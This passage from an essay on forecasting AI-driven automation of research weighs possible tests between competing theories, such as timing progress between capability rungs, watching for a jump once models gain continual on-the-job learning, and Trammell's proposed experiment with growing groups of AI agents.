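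One suggestion is to watch how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. This could give some warning, but it has the same problem as counting breakthroughs, because nobody knows whether the rungs are equally far apart. A better test would be one for which the four pictures imply different results. For instance, if AI keeps automating tasks and researchers keep finding new ones that only people can do, that would favour the fourth picture.

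The ability to keep learning on the job could provide another test. Toner and colleagues list it among the likely requirements for a high degree of automation, and it resembles the second item on Russell's list. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. If this ability is a missing piece, research should speed up abruptly once developers supply it. If little changes, that would refute this particular theory of a last missing piece, which ten years of smooth progress could never do. Trammell's proposed experiment with increasingly large groups of AI agents would measure the width of research more directly, and laboratories could run it now.
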